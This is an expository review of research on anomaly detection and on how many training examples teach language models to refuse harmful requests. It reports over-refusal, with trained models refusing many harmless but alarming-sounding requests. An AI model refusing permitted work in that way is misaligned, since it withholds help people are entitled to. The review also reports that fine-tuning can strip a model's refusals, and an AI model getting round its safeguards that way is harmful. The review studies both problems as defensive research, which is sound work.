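A developer can build a detector that blocks everything outside a tight boundary around what is permitted, or one that permits everything outside a boundary around known violations. The first design blocks a new kind of violation unless it looks permitted, while the second catches it only if it resembles a known one. People face the same choice between Mikhail's principles of residual prohibition and natural liberty. Guard models trained on labelled harms are closer to the second design, while some alignment researchers have proposed the first for AI systems' goals.

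Low open-space risk helps a detector catch unseen kinds of violation only in the first design. In the second, a tighter boundary around known violations makes the detector miss more unseen kinds.

OpenMax (2016) adds an "unknown" option to a deep network. An ordinary network's probabilities add up to 1 over the known classes, so it assigns every input to one of them. OpenMax records the network's average internal activity for each class and how far the most unusual training examples lie from that average. If a new input lies unusually far from the averages of its top-scoring classes, OpenMax moves part of their scores to "unknown".

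### How a one-class loss works

Anomaly detection usually follows the first design. Researchers call the acceptable class "normal" and everything else anomalous. If the permitted items are the normal class, a labelled anomaly is a violation.

A method called Deep SVDD trains a network φ to turn each normal input into a point near a fixed centre *c*. Its loss is the average squared distance from the centre:

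*L* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ ‖φ(*x*ᵢ) − *c*‖²

At test time, an input's anomaly score is its squared distance from the centre. But a network trained only on normal inputs could learn to map every input to the centre, the same shortcut that negatives prevent in contrastive training.

Outliers, which are training examples known not to be normal, rule out that shortcut. Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022), in *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, use them in a method called hypersphere classification. It puts the centre at zero and treats e^(−*d*) as the probability that an input is normal, where *d* is its squared distance from the centre. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label:

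- For a normal input, the loss is *d*.
- For an outlier, the loss is −ln(1 − e^(−*d*)).

At a squared distance of 0.1 from the centre, the loss is 0.1 for a normal input and 2.35 for an outlier. At a squared distance of 3, the losses are 3 and 0.05. Training therefore pulls normal inputs towards the centre and pushes outliers away until they are too far out to have much further effect. An ordinary classifier only has to put the two groups on opposite sides of a flat boundary in its final layer, so the normal side extends without limit. In their experiments, Liznerski and colleagues replaced the squared distance with a similar function that is less sensitive to extreme values.

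### How few outliers are enough?

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced the term "outlier exposure" in 2019 for training with a large collection of outliers, such as random images from the internet. Liznerski and colleagues tested how many outliers a detector needs. They treated each of 30 ImageNet classes, such as airliners, in turn as normal and used photographs from the other 29 as the test anomalies. The training outliers came from ImageNet categories outside these 30, so every anomaly in the test was of an unseen kind.

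They report AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct alarms against false ones. It equals the probability that a detector scores a random anomaly higher than a random normal item, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. If a detector scores three normal images 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and two anomalies 0.5 and 0.9, it ranks five of the six pairs correctly, so its AUC is 83%.

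| Method on ImageNet | Outliers in training | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | None | 61.1% |
| CSI, the best earlier method | None | 91.6% |
| Hypersphere classification | One, chosen by search | 79.3% |
| Ordinary classifier | About 256, chosen at random | Above 91.6% |
| Hypersphere classification | Full collection | 97.3% |
| Ordinary classifier | Full collection | 97.7% |

The 256 images are surprisingly few to represent everything that is not an airliner. Diversity mattered less than the researchers expected. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a classifier trained to tell automobiles from beavers was competitive at detecting things that were not automobiles, even though the test contained no beavers.

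With very few outliers, hypersphere classification did better than an ordinary classifier, but the classifier overtook it at 8 outliers on CIFAR-10 and at about 32 on ImageNet. A one-class method can learn roughly what is anomalous from the normal images, while a classifier depends entirely on the outliers to learn what to reject.

The result for one image is less useful than it sounds. Liznerski and colleagues found the image with an evolutionary search of 50 rounds, with 64 candidates per round. They ranked the candidates by the test-set AUC of networks trained on them, so the search used the anomalies that the detector was supposed to find unaided. The figure is also an average over only ten of the 30 classes. A badly chosen image can do harm, and the worst ones reduced an ordinary classifier to 26.3%, far below chance. For hypersphere classification, the best single image helped about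 as much as 32 random ones.

Outliers with colours similar to those of the normal images were more often among the worst choices. Near misses may therefore be a poor choice when a detector has only one or two outliers, although other researchers have found them useful in larger sets.

A detector with a high AUC can still miss many anomalies. If the scores of normal items and anomalies follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 79.3% catches only about 31% of anomalies when it wrongly flags 5% of normal items. With an AUC of 97.7%, it catches about 88%.

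### Where random outliers fail

Liznerski and colleagues also reversed the task, treating one class as anomalous and all the others as normal. The detectors then needed more outliers to do well. Safety training is more like this version, because permitted requests are also varied, ranging from recipes to tax advice.

Random outliers are also harder to obtain for a forbidden category. Almost any image from the internet is a valid outlier for a detector that flags anything other than an airliner. But most random requests to a language model are harmless, and labelling them as violations would teach the model to refuse harmless requests.

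Subtle anomalies were harder to detect. MVTec-AD contains photographs of manufactured objects such as screws and bottles, some with small defects. Even with the full collection of outliers, hypersphere classification reached only about 70% and an ordinary classifier 66%, while a specialised method scored about 99%. Adding more random photographs made almost no difference, because pictures of cats and trucks contain little information about a damaged screw thread. Adding them also had little effect on a test with textures, where the best result was 73.3%.

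### What pretraining changes

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million images paired with text to give matching images and descriptions similar internal representations. Liznerski and colleagues turned it into an anomaly detector without further training. They compared each test image with two phrases, such as "a photo of an airliner" and "a photo of something". The closer the image was to the second phrase relative to the first, the higher its anomaly score.

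| Test | Ordinary classifier with outliers | CLIP with no outliers | CLIP trained further with outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 97.7% | 99.88% | 99.90% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.1% | 98.5% | 99.6% |
| Bird species | 84.1% | 97.1% | 97.5% |
| Textures | 73.3% | 90.2% | 94.6% |
| Handwritten digits | 98.4% | 59.0% | 96.0% |

CLIP needed no outliers because it could already distinguish most of these classes, and the phrase specified which one was normal. On handwritten digits, where it did little better than guessing, further training with outliers raised its score by 37 points. Even when CLIP was given no outliers, its pretraining data may have included the kinds of things that served as anomalies. Liznerski and colleagues raise this concern but cite tests in which CLIP's developers removed overlapping images and saw little change on average.

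According to *The Evolution of Video Anomaly Detection* (2025), pretrained vision-language models are gradually replacing purpose-built open-set detectors for video, often without being trained on the task.

### When known anomalies make a detector worse

Random outliers come from many sources, but a developer's labelled violations may all be of one kind. Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, tested the second case with small pictures of clothing. Tops counted as normal, and each detector trained on 6,000 of them. They compared Deep SVDD, which used no anomalies, with Deep SAD, a version that also learned from labelled anomalies. In the tests with only one kind of labelled anomaly, Deep SAD was given either 600 shirts or 600 sneakers. The table shows the share of each kind of anomaly that the detectors caught when set to flag 5% of tops.

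| Kind in the test | No anomalies in training | Shirts | Sneakers | Half shirts, half sneakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirt | 9% | 71% | 11% | 69% |
| Pullover | 13% | 90% | 13% | 90% |
| Coat | 14% | 92% | 13% | 91% |
| Dress | 17% | 24% | 16% | 23% |
| Bag | 49% | 38% | 80% | 63% |
| Trousers | 32% | 7% | 31% | 5% |
| Boot | 92% | 29% | 100% | 95% |
| Sandal | 30% | 26% | 99% | 92% |
| Sneaker | 55% | 12% | 100% | 100% |

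Training on shirts made the detector much better at catching pullovers and coats, which look like shirts, but it then missed most boots. Its average detection rate for the eight unseen kinds rose only from 38% to 40%. Training on sneakers raised the average for unseen kinds from 32% to 45% and did not noticeably lower the rate for any of them. Training on both shirts and sneakers raised the average for the seven remaining kinds from 35% to 66%, although the detector still missed nearly all trousers.

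Ye and colleagues suggest that the harm depends on how closely the labelled anomalies resemble normal items. Shirts look like tops, so the network must change its scoring a lot to separate them, which affects other kinds unpredictably. Sneakers are easy to separate from tops. Joshi and He saw a similar effect with minimal edits, where training on one type of near miss sometimes made their model worse at others. The size of the harm also depends on the detector. With a pair of detectors that reconstruct images, training on shirts reduced the detection of boots only from 98% to 90%, but the detection of sandals from 82% to 46%.

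Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in recordings of mobile phone signals. Deep SVDD, trained without any attacks, caught 99% of two kinds of wideband attack. After training on a narrowband attack that resembled normal use, Deep SAD caught only 38% of one kind and 50% of the other.

Real anomalies of one kind can be less useful than random outliers. In *Reimagining Anomalies* (2024), the normal images were red digits and the digit one. A classifier trained with random outliers had an AUC of 98%, but one trained with real anomalies that were all blue had an AUC of 75%, probably because it learned to look for blue.

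### One example or ten?

Ding, Pang and Shen (2022), in *Catching Both Gray and Black Swans*, gave detectors one or ten examples of a single kind of anomaly and tested them only on other kinds. DevNet is an earlier detector that learns from labelled anomalies, while KDAD learns only from normal images. DRA, the researchers' own method, uses separate parts of a network to look for different signs of an anomaly. One part learns from the known anomalies and another from artificial ones, which the researchers usually made by pasting pieces of normal images in the wrong place. A third compares each image with the average of five normal ones, and a fourth learns what normal images look like as a whole. The table shows AUC on unseen kinds.

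| Images | KDAD | DevNet, one example | DevNet, ten | DRA, one | DRA, ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet | 77.9% | 76.7% | 84.7% | 90.1% | 93.5% |
| Metal nuts | 73.4% | 85.5% | 96.5% | 93.2% | 94.5% |
| Fabric | 58.0% | 64.6% | 68.3% | 68.4% | 73.3% |
| Solar cells | 73.7% | 64.8% | 70.2% | 70.3% | 76.6% |
| Mars photographs | 64.4% | 51.1% | 58.8% | 66.7% | 69.5% |
| Endoscopy | 40.3% | 59.5% | 82.2% | 70.0% | 84.4% |

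Ding and colleagues say that earlier detectors trained on anomalies overfit to the kind they have seen and do worse than KDAD on most of the datasets. But in their reported averages, these detectors beat KDAD in 27 of 48 comparisons, which cover four detectors, six datasets and two numbers of training anomalies. Eight of those wins came on the endoscopy images, where KDAD did worse than guessing. KDAD also uses a different network from the others, so training on anomalies may not explain the whole difference.

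DRA beat KDAD on five of the six datasets with one example and on all six with ten. Known anomalies can therefore help with unseen kinds if the detector also has other ways to detect anomalies. *The Selection Rule Decides the Winner* (2026) takes a similar approach to finding anomalies in networks of connected items. Its detector learns from one kind of anomaly but mainly models what is normal, and it adds artificial anomalies on some datasets.

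More examples of one kind don't always help. *IMPACT* (2026) tests a detector on time-series data with one to 20 labelled anomalies. When all of them came from one class, adding more made the detector worse at catching unseen kinds on two datasets but steadily better on two larger, more complex ones.

Other recent results conflict on whether a few labels help. In simulations of industrial faults, *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) found that detectors trained without labels were best until there were at least 20 to 50 labelled anomalies. The number of anomalies mattered more than their share of the training data. *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) reports that a simple detector trained on a few labelled failures did better than complex ones trained on none, with an average rank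 of 3.0 against 3.8 for one of the complex detectors. However, the failures in that test came later than the labelled ones and may have been of the same kinds.

### Can a detector learn to recognise unknown classes at all?

Theorists of out-of-distribution detection study when a learner trained only on known classes can recognise inputs from unknown ones. Fang, Li and colleagues proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) that no method works in every case.

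One obstacle is that violations can look the same as permitted requests. Suppose the same wording appears in 10% of permitted requests and 10% of violations of an unknown kind. Blocking that wording causes fewer errors than allowing it only if more than half of all requests are violations. A learner that has seen only permitted requests can't estimate that proportion, so it can't determine which rule is better.

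Fang and colleagues also proved that detection can be impossible when the known and unknown classes don't overlap, because a finite sample of permitted requests doesn't show how far the permitted category extends. A later extension, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), proves similar limits for AUC, which doesn't depend on how common the unknown classes are. In both works, detection is most promising when unknown classes differ clearly from known ones in content and style.

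*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that the difference is sufficient if every unknown input lies more than a known distance τ from every normal one. The learner can then accept anything within τ of a normal training example and reject the rest. This rule never accepts an unknown input, and it wrongly rejects fewer normal ones as the sample grows. If the normal region also has a known maximum width, a fixed number of examples is enough for any chosen level of accuracy.

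That number can be very large. If the normal region is a square with sides of 10τ, the learner needs at least 32 examples to cover it with circles of radius τ. Covering the equivalent region in ten dimensions takes at least 3.9 billion. The first design can therefore work without examples of violations only if it has a great many permitted examples or a representation in which a few are enough.

Permitted examples that lie close to forbidden ones make the problem harder because they leave only a small gap between the two categories. A pretrained model can help if its internal representation widens that gap or describes the permitted region with fewer dimensions.

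## How many examples does it take to teach a language model to refuse?

A pretrained language model that already distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones may need only a few examples to start refusing the harmful ones. Published training sets range from a single example to more than 260,000, and much of this variation comes from differences between the starting models.

Some of those models had no refusal training. Others were aligned (already trained to refuse harmful requests), and the researchers wanted to extend their refusals. A few were aligned models that had lost their refusals in later training. The number of examples needed for one of these starting points is a poor guide to the number needed for the others.

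### Models with no refusal training

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, an early Meta model, on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 safety examples. Each safety example paired a harmful instruction with a safe reply from GPT-3.5, usually a refusal.

When trained without safety examples, the model gave unsafe replies to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Bianchi and colleagues used another model to score the harmfulness of replies from 0 to 4. Adding 100 safety examples started to lower the average score, and adding 500 to 1,000 lowered it substantially. Even 1,000 examples made up less than 5% of the training set. LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B showed a similar pattern.

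Raising the number of safety examples to 2,000 made the model respond with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 harmless prompts, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" The researchers suspect this happened because the training set had too few harmless prompts that resembled unsafe ones.

The form of the examples mattered as well as their number. The harmful instructions were originally questions, such as "How do I break into a house?", and GPT-3.5 rewrote them as commands to write a guide. Models trained on the original questions complied with harmful commands more often than models trained on the rewritten commands, even though both sets covered the same subjects.

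Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, provide newer evidence on where the gains level off. They trained two models on three large safety collections and on random samples of 2,400 examples from each. The models were Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B-Base and a version of Llama 3.1 trained on ordinary instructions. The table shows averages over six tests with harmful requests and five with harmless requests that resemble them.

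| Training set | Llama: harmful answered | Llama: harmless refused | Qwen: harmful answered | Qwen: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIDENT-Edge, 2,400 | 2.3% | 52.0% | 5.1% | 35.4% |
| TRIDENT-Edge, all 19,000 | 2.0% | 49.2% | 2.8% | 40.3% |
| TRIDENT-Core, 2,400 | 3.1% | 47.8% | 4.2% | 35.3% |
| TRIDENT-Core, all 26,000 | 2.5% | 50.7% | 3.9% | 37.4% |
| WildJailbreak, 2,400 | 17.7% | 36.8% | 10.2% | 33.2% |
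| WildJailbreak, all 262,000 | 10.8% | 28.5% | 10.1% | 28.5% |
| Li and colleagues' set, 2,400 | 4.4% | 27.7% | 9.7% | 15.9% |

Training on a full TRIDENT collection instead of 2,400 random examples from it, an 8- to 11-fold increase, lowered harmful compliance by at most 2.3 percentage points. Training on all 262,000 WildJailbreak examples instead of 2,400, about 109 times as many, lowered it by 7 points for Llama and hardly at all for Qwen. The choice of collection made more difference, since 2,400 random examples from either TRIDENT collection prevented more harmful answers than all of WildJailbreak.

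Li and colleagues built a set from 1,200 violations and 1,200 permitted neighbours. They chose violations that activated as many different harm-related features inside a language model as possible, relative to their length. Their set had the best combined score for both models, but it beat TRIDENT only because the models trained on it wrongly refused fewer requests. Those models also let through more harmful requests than the ones trained on random TRIDENT samples.

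### A thousand examples for reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *STAR-1*, trained five of them on 1,000 safety examples. DeepSeek had made these models by training versions of Qwen and Llama on the outputs of its reasoning model R1. Before the safety training, they already gave safe answers to between 36% and 68% of harmful requests, and the larger models did better.

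Wang and colleagues chose the 1,000 examples from a pool of 529,816 harmful requests, gathered from 18 sources. Removing near-duplicates left 40,961. R1 wrote a chain of thought and an answer for each, using a written policy for the relevant kind of harm. GPT-4o then scored the results for safety, relevance to the policy and sound reasoning, and only 2,368 received full marks on all three. The researchers then removed examples from the most common sources and kinds of harm until 1,000 remained.

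Training on these examples raised the average share of safe answers to between 90% and 96%. The next table shows the average share of harmful requests that the two smallest models answered unsafely after training on these examples or on SafeChain, an earlier collection of 40,000 examples with reasoning.

| Training set | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2% | 54.6% |
| SafeChain, 1,000 at random | 33.9% | 32.9% |
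| SafeChain, all 40,000 | 28.7% | 29.4% |
| STAR-1, 1,000 with lower scores | 24.0% | 16.1% |
| STAR-1, 1,000 with top scores | 9.7% | 6.7% |
| The same 1,000 without the reasoning | 45.9% | 20.8% |

Using 40 times as much SafeChain data helped much less than using 1,000 better examples. As the last row shows, the same requests and answers lost most of their effect on the smallest model when the reasoning was removed. They lost less on an 8-billion-weight Llama model, which gave unsafe answers 10.5% of the time without the reasoning and 5.4% with it.

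*ThinkSafe* (2026) also compares different training answers with the number of examples fixed. Training on reasoning the model generated itself led to an average harm rate of 4.5%, compared with 11.5% for SafePath, which adds a fixed opening sentence about safety to the model's reasoning on harmful requests.

The number of examples needed can vary by a factor of 30, depending on how developers select them. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that 700 selected examples worked about as well as the full set of 40,000. Selecting examples with a guard model took 5,616 to get similar results, and selecting them by keywords took 21,566.

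### Extending the refusals of an aligned model

Wang and colleagues also used their 1,000 examples to train three aligned models that answer without a chain of thought. These models already handled plain harmful requests well but often complied with disguised ones. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, gave safe answers to 99% of one set of plain requests but only 73% of a disguised set. After training on the examples without their reasoning, it gave safe answers to nearly 100% of both. Including the reasoning made the examples less effective for all three models, though it had made them more effective for the reasoning models.

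*Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) describes a similar test with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another aligned model. The researchers trained it on 100, 500, 1,000 or 5,000 examples from a collection of 80,000, and a small subset worked about as well as the whole collection. They went through each subset 15 times, so they reduced the amount of training by less than they reduced the number of examples. Training on a wider range of disguises also helped models resist disguises they had not seen.

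*Safe Unlearning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used far fewer examples, only 20 harmful questions. Its main starting model, Vicuna 7B, was weak on safety but already refused some requests. Bianchi and colleagues point out that Vicuna was trained on shared ChatGPT conversations and picked up some of ChatGPT's refusals from them. In one test, the starting model answered only 7% of the plain harmful questions, but 82.6% of the same questions when they were disguised.

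Unlike most refusal training, which only makes refusals more likely, this method also trains directly against harmful answers. In the main experiment, each of 100 harmful questions came with one refusal and five harmful answers. Training raised the probability of the refusal and lowered that of the harmful answers, while 500 harmless questions with helpful answers preserved ordinary behaviour. The push against a harmful answer weakens as that answer becomes less likely. A simpler version that kept pushing at full strength often made the models produce repetitive nonsense.

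Training on the refusals alone reduced harmful compliance on new disguised questions from 82.6% to 68.6%. Adding the harmful answers reduced it to 4.4%, even though the training questions contained no disguises. With 20 questions instead of 100, the rate was 7.7%. Learning from so few questions therefore depended on showing the model forbidden outputs as well as forbidden requests. If the 20-question experiment also used five harmful answers per question, it included 100 harmful answers.

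The researchers attribute the result to the steps and phrases that many harmful answers share, such as "Here are a few ways", even when the questions differ. When the user asked how to throw a friend's phone in a river and blame someone else, training reduced the probability of a word in such an opening from 42% to almost zero. When the user asked about unusual Christmas traditions, the probability of a similar opening fell only from 95% to 93%, so the model had not simply unlearned the phrase.

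Some weaknesses remained despite the low average. For 45% of the test questions, at least one of 21 phrasings still drew an answer that a classifier labeled unsafe. Zhang, Yang and colleagues note that many of these answers only agreed to help and gave no specific steps. After training, Vicuna also refused 24% of harmless requests that sounded alarming, up from 8%.

### Repairing lost refusals with one example

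Companies such as OpenAI let customers fine-tune their models, and this can weaken refusals even when the customer's data is harmless. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Safety at One Shot* that training Llama 3.1 8B to summarise conversations raised its rate of compliance with harmful requests from 1.5% to 30.9%, and that training it on harmful material raised the rate to 95.5%. They then repaired the models with a single safety example.

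To find that example, the researchers collected 256 harmful requests from 11 categories, each with a refusal from the original Llama 2 model. They searched for the one that would give the smallest value of this sum after training:

*D*(original, repaired) on harmful requests + *D*(damaged, repaired) on the customer's task

Here *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two models' output probabilities differ. The first term is small if the repaired model responds to harmful requests as the original did, and the second is small if it still does the customer's task as well as the damaged model. The full formula also penalizes the number of examples, but this penalty is the same whichever single example is chosen.

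The chosen example pairs a question about how to bypass system security checks with a brief refusal. The researchers trained each damaged model on it for ten passes. They used ten examples for GPT-4.1 because OpenAI's service doesn't accept fewer. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model answered.

| Model | Original | After harmful training | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
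| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 95.2% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 96.4% | 0.0% |

Additional training on harmful examples did not make the model noticeably harder to repair. The repair had almost no effect on the model's performance on the customer's task, but adding more safety examples lowered that performance and improved safety only slightly further. Zhang, He and colleagues did not test the repaired models on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so it is unknown how much the repair increases over-refusal.

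The count of one example also omits much of what the repair required. The search for that example used 256 candidates, along with a set of harmful requests and the original model's responses. A developer who still had the original model could instead repeat the customer's training from it with better safeguards.

### Why one example can be enough

Zhang, He and colleagues explain the result by the direction in which a refusal changes the model's weights. Their argument has five steps:

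1. Training on an example begins with a gradient, which gives the change to each weight that would most quickly make the refusal more likely. The weights in each part of the network form a matrix, a large grid of numbers, so the gradient is a matrix too.
2. A standard technique called singular value decomposition splits the gradient into a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength σ. A matrix made up of only a few patterns has low rank.
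3. Most of the gradient lies in a few strong patterns. The researchers measured this by squaring the strengths. If a gradient had three patterns with strengths 10, 3 and 1, the first would account for 100 out of 110, or 91%. In Llama 3.1, the strongest 20 patterns accounted for 92%, and in the other three open models they accounted for 86% to 95%.
4. Different refusals produce similar patterns. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the chosen example's gradient and the average gradient for all 256 candidates was between 0.85 and 0.94.
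5. Changing a damaged model along only the strongest 20 to 50 patterns brought its refusals back to about their original level.

The researchers also report that these patterns are nearly opposite in direction to the changes that harmful training makes. If so, a single refusal can reverse much of the damage because most refusals would push the model in the same direction.

Low rank alone is weaker evidence than it seems. The gradient for a weight matrix is a sum of patterns, one for each token (a word or part of a word), so any short example produces a low-rank gradient, whether or not it concerns safety. Some overlap with the average is also expected, because the refusals in all the candidates came from the same model. The fifth step is more convincing because it changes how the models behave. However, when the researchers made the correction too large, the model began to refuse harmless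 requests.

They also prove that if the loss has the assumed low-rank structure, the number of training steps needed grows with the loss's effective rank, not with the number of weights in the model. Consistent with this, Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights all recovered within ten passes. But the theorem only covers how quickly a model learns the example it trains on. It doesn't prove that learning to refuse one request will restore the refusal of others.

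### Restoring a category and teaching one

A simplified example shows why repair can take so little training data. Suppose a language model gives every request a harmfulness score between 0 and 1, and refuses those above 0.5. Harmful training raises the threshold to 0.95 but leaves the scores unchanged. If a developer then trains the model to refuse one request that scores 0.6, the threshold falls below 0.6. The model again refuses requests about burglary and forgery, and perhaps the one about the aunt's savings, although the training request was unrelated to them.

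Suppose the developer wants to forbid something the model scores at 0.1. Lowering the threshold that far would make the model refuse almost everything, so the developer has to change the scores instead. This makes teaching a forbidden category different from restoring one, because one example gives little indication of which other scores should change.

The results for Mistral and Qwen fit the idea of restoration, because each model ended up fairly close to its own starting point. Mistral still answered 16.4% of harmful requests, and up to 22.8% after other kinds of damaging training. If the example had taught the models what harm is, they should have ended up at similar levels, since they all received the same example and took the same test.

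The content of the example also mattered surprisingly little. In one example the researchers took from a public collection, the user writes "Tell me something bad" and the reply is "I don't understand what you're asking for." The reply is barely a refusal, and the request contains almost no information about what is forbidden. Yet training on this example brought both Llama models back to 0%, Qwen to 11.7% and Mistral to 19.6%.

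Examples of a single kind of harm also restored most refusals, leaving Llama 2 answering between 0.6% and 16.4% of harmful requests, depending on the kind. A request for malware worked worst, while the chosen example about security checks, which is also about computers, left Llama 2 answering no harmful requests. The subject of the request therefore can't fully explain why some examples work better. In the simplified model, a request closer to the original threshold would restore more refusals, but Zhang, He and colleagues did not test this.

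Krasnodębska and colleagues also restored refusals by training altered Llama models on 2,889 English examples. The one-example result suggests that they might have needed far fewer, although the two teams' models had lost their refusals in different ways.

A model with no refusal training may already have learned much of the category. When Bianchi and colleagues asked a model trained without safety examples for its opinion of hateful claims, it gave safe answers, but it complied when they told it to write arguments for the same claims. Adding safety examples may therefore have taught the model when to apply a distinction it could already make, much as the wrong answers in Hamdan and Yuret's work seemed to draw on knowledge from pretraining.

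These studies mostly concern familiar harms such as crime, violence and hatred, which people have discussed at length in the text that models learn from. A bank might want its model to avoid a more unusual category, such as any comparison between two of its savings products. The model may not already know as much about that category, so the counts below are not estimates of how many examples the bank would need.

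The studies used different tests and ways of judging answers, so their percentages are only roughly comparable. Arrows show the change from before to after training, and a dash means the main results include no figure.

| Starting model | Study | Examples | What was new in the test | Harmful requests answered | Harmless lookalikes refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, no refusal training | Bianchi and colleagues | 500 to 1,000 | Instances, some wording | Harm score much lower | Over half with 2,000 examples |
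| Llama 3.1 trained on ordinary instructions | Li and colleagues | 2,400, half of them permitted | Instances, wording | 4.4% after training | 27.7% after training |
| Five reasoning models, some safe behaviour | Wang and colleagues | 1,000 | Instances, wording | 32–64% → 4–10% | About 31% after training, for two models |
| Three aligned models | Wang and colleagues | 1,000, without reasoning | Instances, wording | 15–19% → 2–5% | – |
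| Aligned Llama 8B | Gupta, Shah and Zhang | About 1,200, hardest half | Instances | 11.5% → 2.1% | 22.4% → 83.8% |
| Vicuna 7B, some refusals | *Safe Unlearning* | 100 questions, 500 harmful answers | Instances, wording | 82.6% → 4.4% | 8% → 24% |
| Vicuna 7B, some refusals | *Safe Unlearning* | 20 questions | Instances, wording | 82.6% → 7.7% | – |
| Five aligned models with damaged refusals | *Safety at One Shot* | 1, or 10 for GPT-4.1 | Kinds absent from the example, though not new to the original models | 95–99% → 0–16% | Not tested |

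## Does refusal learned on some kinds of harm carry over to other kinds?

Refusal often carries over to kinds of harm that the training examples left out, at least in models that already refuse some requests. In *Safety at One Shot*, an example of one kind of harm restored most of the refusals that Llama 2 had lost for other kinds of harm. A more systematic test is to train on each kind of harm in turn and test on all of them.

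### Training on one kind and testing on the rest

Kasliwal and colleagues tested this with C-ΔΘ, their method for editing a small part of a model's weights. They used five kinds of request: crime planning, hate speech, sexual content, questions that call for a doctor's opinion, and questions that call for a lawyer's. For each kind, they trained two copies of a model on the same 700 requests. One copy learned to begin its replies with a refusal such as "I can't assist with that", and the other learned to begin by agreeing. They then subtracted the second copy's weights from the first's, scaled the difference, and added it to the original model's weights.

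They tested the resulting five edited versions of each model on SORRY-Bench, using ten requests for each of its 44 categories. The table shows the percentage of requests refused, with Llama 3.1 8B first in each cell and Gemma 3 4B second. Bold marks the cases where the training and test kinds of harm match.

| Test requests (number) | Unedited | Trained on crime | Hate | Health | Legal | Sexual |
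|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime (180) | 88 / 64 | **98 / 93** | 96 / 85 | 97 / 94 | 99 / 86 | 99 / 92 |
| Hate and related (80) | 76 / 65 | 95 / 93 | **86 / 84** | 95 / 91 | 95 / 86 | 96 / 94 |
| Health (10) | 50 / 10 | 90 / 60 | 80 / 60 | **80 / 50** | 90 / 50 | 90 / 70 |
| Legal and related (20) | 65 / 30 | 100 / 95 | 95 / 55 | 100 / 70 | **100 / 75** | 100 / 80 |
| Sexual and related (40) | 68 / 70 | 98 / 90 | 93 / 93 | 95 / 95 | 98 / 90 | **98 / 98** |

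Training on the same kind of harm as the test requests gave no overall advantage. Averaged over the five rows, Llama refused 92% of requests of the kind it had trained on and 95% of other kinds. For Gemma, the averages were 80% and 81%. Some of the differences between columns may come from the size of the edit, which Kasliwal and colleagues chose separately for each version. The Llama version trained on hate speech had the smallest edit and refused the least.

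The versions of Llama trained on medical and legal questions refused unfamiliar kinds of requests more reliably than new questions of the kind they were trained on. The medical version refused 95% of SORRY-Bench as a whole but only 51% of new medical questions. The legal version refused 96% of SORRY-Bench and 43% of new legal questions. These results are consistent with training mainly lowering the model's threshold for refusing. Most SORRY-Bench requests are plainly harmful and would be well above the new threshold, while many questions about an illness or a contract would still fall below it.

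Smaller models showed weaker transfer. The unedited Llama 3.2 1B refused 42% of SORRY-Bench requests, and its edited versions refused between 56% and 71%. The version trained on legal questions refused only two of the 20 legal requests, while the one trained on medical questions refused 11 of them. Each version comes from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

The edited versions of the two models in the table refused between 1% and 11% of harmless requests. But these were ordinary instructions, such as to give three adjectives that describe a day, so the results don't show whether a model trained to refuse medical opinions would still explain the label on a medicine bottle. When López-Ávila and colleagues trained a model to refuse political manipulation, it also began to refuse other kinds of harmful requests and most harmless requests that sounded alarming.

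### A shared signal for refusal

Refusal may transfer because different kinds of harm trigger it through the same internal signal. As a language model reads, it represents each word or part of a word as a list of thousands of numbers, which researchers treat as a point in space. To look for this signal, they average the points for many harmful requests, do the same for harmless ones, and take the direction from the harmless average to the harmful one.

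In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that chat models' refusals depended on activity along one direction in the models' internal activations. Increasing that activity made the models refuse harmless requests too. If requests about burglary and forgery both trigger refusal through this direction, training that strengthens refusal of one should also strengthen refusal of the other.

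Gupta and colleagues only partly reproduced this. Adding the direction made Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.1 70B refuse harmless requests but had no effect on Mistral 7B or Gemma 3 27B. However, four of their five directions failed a check that Arditi and colleagues had used to select directions, so different directions might have worked better.

Kasliwal and colleagues found a similar overlap in the parts of the network that affect refusal. For each kind of harm, they selected the most influential 20% of components in Llama 3.1 8B. On average, two kinds of harm shared about 73% of these components, compared with the 20% expected from random selection. Some of this overlap probably comes from the method, which used the same refusals and agreements to find the components for every kind of harm.

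Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for patterns of activity, called features, that affect refusal. Some features appeared for all seven kinds of harm they studied, and others for only some. The shared features affected refusal more, even compared with features specific to the kind of harm being tested.

### Recognising harm and refusing it

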